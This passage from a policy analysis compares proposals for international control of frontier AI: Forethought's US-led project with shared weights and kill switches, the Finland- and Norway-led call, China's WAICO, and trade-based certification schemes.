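Members could not use more than 10^27 operations to train a model outside the project unless the project approved the run and checked that the model would not learn to automate AI research. That is a thousand times the limit in MIRI's draft for a coalition led by the United States and China. Forethought wants development to continue under a temporary monopoly, so that the sole developer can slow down at a dangerous moment without a competitor overtaking it.

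Votes would follow shares in the project, except that companies could buy shares but not vote.

| Shareholder | Share |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The eight other founders together | 15% |
| All countries in good standing | 10% |
| On sale to later members and companies | 23% |

The United States could take ordinary decisions alone, and the other members could never outvote it. Major decisions, such as when to release a model or how to punish a violation, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine). If all the shares carried votes, the United States and the eight other founders would together have 67 per cent, just enough to pass a major decision. If one founder with an average share dropped out, the rest would have about 65 per cent and would need support from others.

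The partners would need a two-thirds majority to adopt the project's general safety policy. But the list of major decisions does not include pausing a training run, so within that policy the United States could apparently decide alone whether to slow down.

Allies could also physically restrain the project. Half of its computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of all the founding countries would have access to kill switches in the data centres. Forethought doubts that the United States would accept these switches and suggests that each founder could instead own some of the chips and be able to destroy them.

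The project would encrypt the model's weights and divide them among the founders, for instance with Shamir's secret sharing. In the simplest form of this method, the secret is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each holder knows one other point on the line. Any two holders can draw the line and find the secret, but one holder alone learns nothing, because a line through a single point can cross the axis at any height. A more complicated curve could require six of the nine founders to recover the secret. The project would still have to reassemble the weights to run the model, so this protects stored copies better than working ones.

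Forethought thinks the United States might join to share the costs, attract foreign researchers and secure its chip supply. Allies could also threaten to withhold chip-making equipment, close their markets to American AI, or build a rival project, as European countries built Airbus to compete with Boeing. These rewards and threats would matter more if American leaders expected AI to start improving explosively. Forethought thinks they are more likely to see AI as a very important but ordinary technology, like electricity, which would give them less reason to share control. Forethought has also become more hesitant about its own plan, partly because it now thinks ordinary commercial incentives may do more to make AI safe.

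### Lead, offer and accession

Amodei, Belfield and Forethought all expect democracies to get ahead first and bring in their adversaries later. An adversary such as China should accept the offer if

cB > pW.

B is the value of the benefits on offer, c is China's estimate of the chance that the coalition will keep its promises, p is its estimate of its own chance of winning the race, and W is the value of winning. Suppose W is 100 and B is 40. If China thinks it has a 30 per cent chance of winning, it should accept only if it is more than 75 per cent sure that the coalition will deliver. If the coalition's lead grows and China lowers its estimate of winning to 10 per cent, it need only be more than 25 per cent sure.

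This is the case for getting ahead first, but a coalition with an overwhelming lead would need China's cooperation less, so it would have less reason to keep its promises. A bigger lead could therefore lower c as well as p. In the last example, China would refuse if its confidence fell to 20 per cent.

Forethought tries to make the offer more credible by giving outsiders shares. Countries in good standing would receive 10 per cent of the project, half of it divided equally and half by population. If every country qualified, China would get a little under 1 per cent. Even if it also bought every share on sale, it would have about 24 per cent, too little to block a major decision. China would have to give up its own frontier projects for a minority stake in one that the United States controlled.

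China can take some encouragement from Intelsat's history. The United States started with over 60 per cent of the votes under temporary rules, but permanent rules that took effect in 1973 capped any member's vote at 40 per cent. Forethought's treaty would also be temporary, with permanent arrangements due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. But a country that controlled AGI for five years might no longer need anyone's agreement, which was never true of a country that controlled communications satellites. The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat during the organisation's early decades and set up a rival, Intersputnik, in 1971.

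The plan also creates a danger before the offer is made. If democracies announce that they will build powerful AI first and then dictate terms, China has a reason to speed up, steal the weights or sabotage the project while it still can. Supporters of the plan can answer that China would compete anyway, and that losing access to chips slows it more than exclusion motivates it. Nobody can observe how fast China would have moved without chip controls, so the argument can't be settled from the record. Forethought takes the danger seriously enough to make benefits for non-members one of its main design goals.

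### Risks outside the coalition

Jordan Ryan, a former UN official who writes for the Toda Peace Institute, objects that the dangers Amodei describes extend beyond a coalition's borders. A biological weapon designed with AI could kill people regardless of their government's alliances. Inspectors need to see what is happening wherever the risks are, which may be in countries the coalition distrusts. Ryan points out that the nuclear age produced alliances, but also a treaty and an inspection agency designed for rivals as well as allies.

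Ryan adds that many developing countries are especially exposed, because their hospitals have little spare capacity and their infrastructure has weak cyber defences. Amodei mentions these countries once in his June essay, as recipients of benefits. Ryan thinks treating them this way hurts democracies in particular, because their claim to write the rules depends on letting others take part.

The objection is strongest for models that anyone can copy and for Chinese developers, whom a democratic coalition could not inspect. It is weaker for American developers, because a coalition that tested American models and blocked the dangerous ones would also protect people in countries with no vote in it, such as Kenya and Vietnam. Ryan himself welcomes Amodei's proposals for domestic regulation.

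Ryan wants the General Assembly to begin a process on verifying frontier AI, and a body broader than any one coalition to certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary. He concedes that verification has always been difficult for biological and cyber weapons, and concludes that work on it should start early. But the body he proposes would need the consent of Washington and Beijing, which other universal plans lack. He accepts coordination among democracies as a beginning, so he partly disagrees about the order with Amodei, who would start with a closed group and open it later rather than involve everyone from the start.

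### The call led by Finland and Norway

On 21 September 2026 Alexander Stubb, Finland's president, and Jonas Gahr Støre, Norway's prime minister, launched a one-page statement, President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Leaders or foreign ministers of 18 other countries signed it:

- in Europe, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands and Spain
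- in Asia and the Middle East, Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Singapore, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates
- elsewhere, Australia, Canada, Kenya and South Africa

Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries signed the statement, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). Some news reports counted 22 countries, but Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission, which is not a country. The United States, China, Britain and France were absent at the launch, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*. The statement remains open to others.

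The signatories ask companies for transparent safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release and enough access for independent evaluators to assess the risks. A company cannot make testing mandatory for its competitors, so governments would have to pass laws. Eight of the 20 countries belong to the EU, whose AI Act already gives the Commission some of the necessary powers.

The statement asks governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. It also asks UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when AI systems cross capability thresholds. It does not define those thresholds or mention any power for the institution to stop a project or punish anyone.

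The signatories do not call for a slowdown. DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*, citing Politico, reports that Stubb would prefer something like the IAEA inside the UN, but wanted to keep other options open so that nobody rejected the idea merely because the UN was involved. Støre hoped that the G7, and the G20 under Britain's coming presidency, would take it up, since both groups are smaller and more focused.

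Guterres welcomed the call. Teige (2026) reports in *Finland's AI Safety Push* that on 9 November Finland joined other governments, researchers and some of the largest AI companies in a declaration in Paris. The signatories promised to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents. This is probably the text President Macron described at the Barbados summit as the Paris Call for AI Security. It advances the September requests on testing and incident reports, but through pledges rather than laws. The proposed institution still has no founding text, budget or agreed home.

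### What middle powers could withhold

The signatories are mostly middle powers. None could directly stop an American or Chinese training run, so they would have to bargain with what they control.

| Source of leverage | What the signatories have | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Markets | About 15 per cent of the world economy, or a quarter if the whole EU joined in | Developers can keep a dangerous model in-house |
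| Chip equipment | ASML's machines from the Netherlands, with German mirrors and lasers | Existing chips would keep working |
| Data centres | Sites with cheap energy in the Nordic countries and the Gulf | Companies can build elsewhere, and most of the chips are American designs |
| Talent | Universities and researchers, especially in Canada and Europe | People can move |

Chip equipment looks like the most powerful source of leverage because no other company can replace ASML. But an embargo on new machines would take a long time to have an effect, since manufacturers could keep making chips with the machines they already have. Refusing to maintain those machines would disrupt production sooner. The Netherlands would also find it hard to act against the US government's wishes, because ASML makes the light sources for its most advanced machines in California. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan,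 the other main suppliers of chips and equipment, did not sign the call.

Denying companies access to markets is a more usable threat. If the EU, Canada, Australia and Singapore all required the same independent tests before a model went on sale, most companies would probably comply, because one set of tests costs far less than losing those customers. The requirement would not cover a model that a company used only for its own research.

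The main objection to relying on middle powers is that they need the United States more than it needs them. Eleven of the 20 are NATO members, and Chatham House found that most of the 20 want access to American models, which makes them wary of strict rules. If Washington retaliated with tariffs or cut off access to a model, the group might split quickly.

One reply is that allies can ask for less, since, as Forethought points out, their threats need not be very credible if the United States would give up little by agreeing. Letting their experts take part in tests that American companies already run would be a much smaller concession than a limit on training. Middle powers can also draft a text for the great powers to take up later. Ireland sponsored the 1961 UN resolution that led to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, though the treaty became possible only when the United States and the Soviet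 Union agreed on its main terms.

### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed its own organisation in July 2025 and opened the founding agreement for signature in Shanghai a year later. Twenty-nine countries signed on 16 July 2026. Twelve were Asian and 10 were African, and the others included Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela, Belarus, Russia and Serbia, according to Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. The Beijing news site Qianlong reported that Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam signed at the end of July. None of the countries named in these two reports belongs to the G7. By November there were 38 founding members.

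China became the first country to ratify the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) agreement when its legislature approved it on 6 November, and Russia's government accepted it later that month. WAICO is therefore on its way to becoming a standing body with legal status, unlike the Finnish-led group.

The agreement commits WAICO to the purposes of the UN Charter and to AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair", according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists wider access to AI technologies and services among WAICO's objectives. The Russian business site Klerk.ru reports that members will exchange experience and technology, align their national strategies, run joint research and education projects, and bring AI into industry and medicine.

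In November, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun also said that WAICO would concentrate on practical cooperation and building capacity in the Global South, according to the Chinese business news site Yicai. None of these accounts mentions inspectors, limits on training or penalties. WAICO therefore looks like a body for sharing technology with a general commitment to safety, and it would not be able to stop a dangerous advanced AI project.

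The organisation's leverage comes from the help China can offer. Chinese companies release capable models whose weights anyone can download, and China can add training, equipment and finance. For a country that cannot afford American services or fears losing access to them, this may be worth more than a discussion in Geneva. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that Guterres attended the signing and said the next day that every nation needed a seat at the table.

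Critics can object that WAICO's members will come to depend on Chinese technology and that the organisation will serve Beijing, which proposed it, hosts it and keeps the official copy of its treaty. China can reply that membership is open and that WAICO supports the UN as the central forum. The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China launched in 2015, gives some support to both sides. Britain, France and Germany joined as founders and the bank has worked largely like other development banks, but China holds about a quarter of the votes, enough to block the most important decisions.

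Some governments prefer not to choose between the two groups. Kazakhstan and South Africa signed the Finnish-led call and also belong to WAICO, according to Xinhua and the BRICS Africa Channel. They can ask the Finnish-led group for independent testing and WAICO for technology. WAICO could do more for safety if China let it test Chinese models before release, because no Western group has that access. But neither Xi nor the foreign ministry has proposed this.

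### Binding outsiders through trade

A coalition that wants to influence countries outside it can make trade depend on how well they regulate AI. Robert Trager and colleagues proposed such a scheme in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). An International AI Organization would check each country's laws and regulators against a common standard. It would certify countries rather than companies, so its auditors would mostly deal with officials and see fewer of the companies' secrets.

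The certificate would matter because members would ban imports from uncertified countries if the goods were made using AI. They could also refuse to sell those countries specialised chips. A country that did not enforce these bans could lose its own certificate, which would discourage members from making private deals with outsiders. Belfield's chip agreement works on a similar principle but uses only the supply of chips.

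Suppose an uncertified country earns $10 billion a year from exports that involve AI, and proper regulation would cost it $2 billion a year. It should seek a certificate once certified countries buy more than a fifth of those exports. If its sales were spread in proportion to the size of each economy, the 20 countries behind the Finnish-led call would buy too little to persuade it, but they would buy enough if the rest of the EU joined them. Each new member would then raise the cost of staying outside for the remaining countries.

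Since 2010, the EU has similarly been able to ban fish imports from countries that fail to control illegal fishing. In 2015 it warned Thailand, a large seafood exporter, that it could face a ban. Thailand had not consented to the EU's rules, but it rewrote its fishing laws and strengthened inspections to keep its access to the EU market. The EU withdrew the warning in 2019.

Import bans would be harder to enforce for AI than for fish. A customs officer can ask for a fishing boat's catch certificate but cannot tell whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design a car. As AI spreads, almost every product may involve it, so members would probably have to limit the ban to AI services and chips. The bans could also lead to disputes at the World Trade Organization. In a case about shrimp and sea turtles, its judges accepted in 2001 that a country may restrict imports because of how they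 are produced, but only after the United States had changed its rules to treat exporters more fairly.

The scheme would be weakest against the United States and China, which have huge home markets and could absorb the loss of some exports more easily than Thailand could. Middle powers might also refuse to ban American services that their own businesses depended on. A group that included the United States could make a much stronger threat, but its members could be tempted to be too lenient in certifying friendly states, as nuclear suppliers were when they made an exception for India. Trager and colleagues confine the scheme to civilian AI, so it would not cover military projects.

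### Which jobs each coalition would do

The table compares the coalitions on the six jobs of a control body, assuming each group carries out its plans. The column on democracies follows Forethought's design. The one on middle powers assumes the signatories of the Finnish-led call agree on common tests and enforce them through trade, which they have not yet promised to do. The last column follows MIRI's draft.

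| Job | Democracies led by the US | Middle powers | WAICO | US and China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting rules | Supplied, for members | Partly supplied: rules for products sold to them | Missing: only general aims | Supplied |
| Deciding | Supplied: the US can settle most questions alone | Missing: no voting body yet | Missing: no announced role in judging AI projects | Partly supplied: either side can block |
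| Inspecting | Partly supplied: nothing inside China unless it joins | Partly supplied: models that companies submit for testing | Missing | Partly supplied: declared sites, but each side can veto surprise visits |
| Protecting secrets | Partly supplied: divided weights and guarded sites | Missing | Missing | Partly supplied: rival inspectors see a great deal |
| Enforcing | Partly supplied: chips and trade against outsiders, little against the US | Partly supplied: market access | Missing | Partly supplied: strong against others, but only force against each other |
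| Representing those affected | Partly supplied: a small share for outsiders | Partly supplied: 20 countries from several regions | Partly supplied: 38 countries, many of them developing | Missing: others have no vote |
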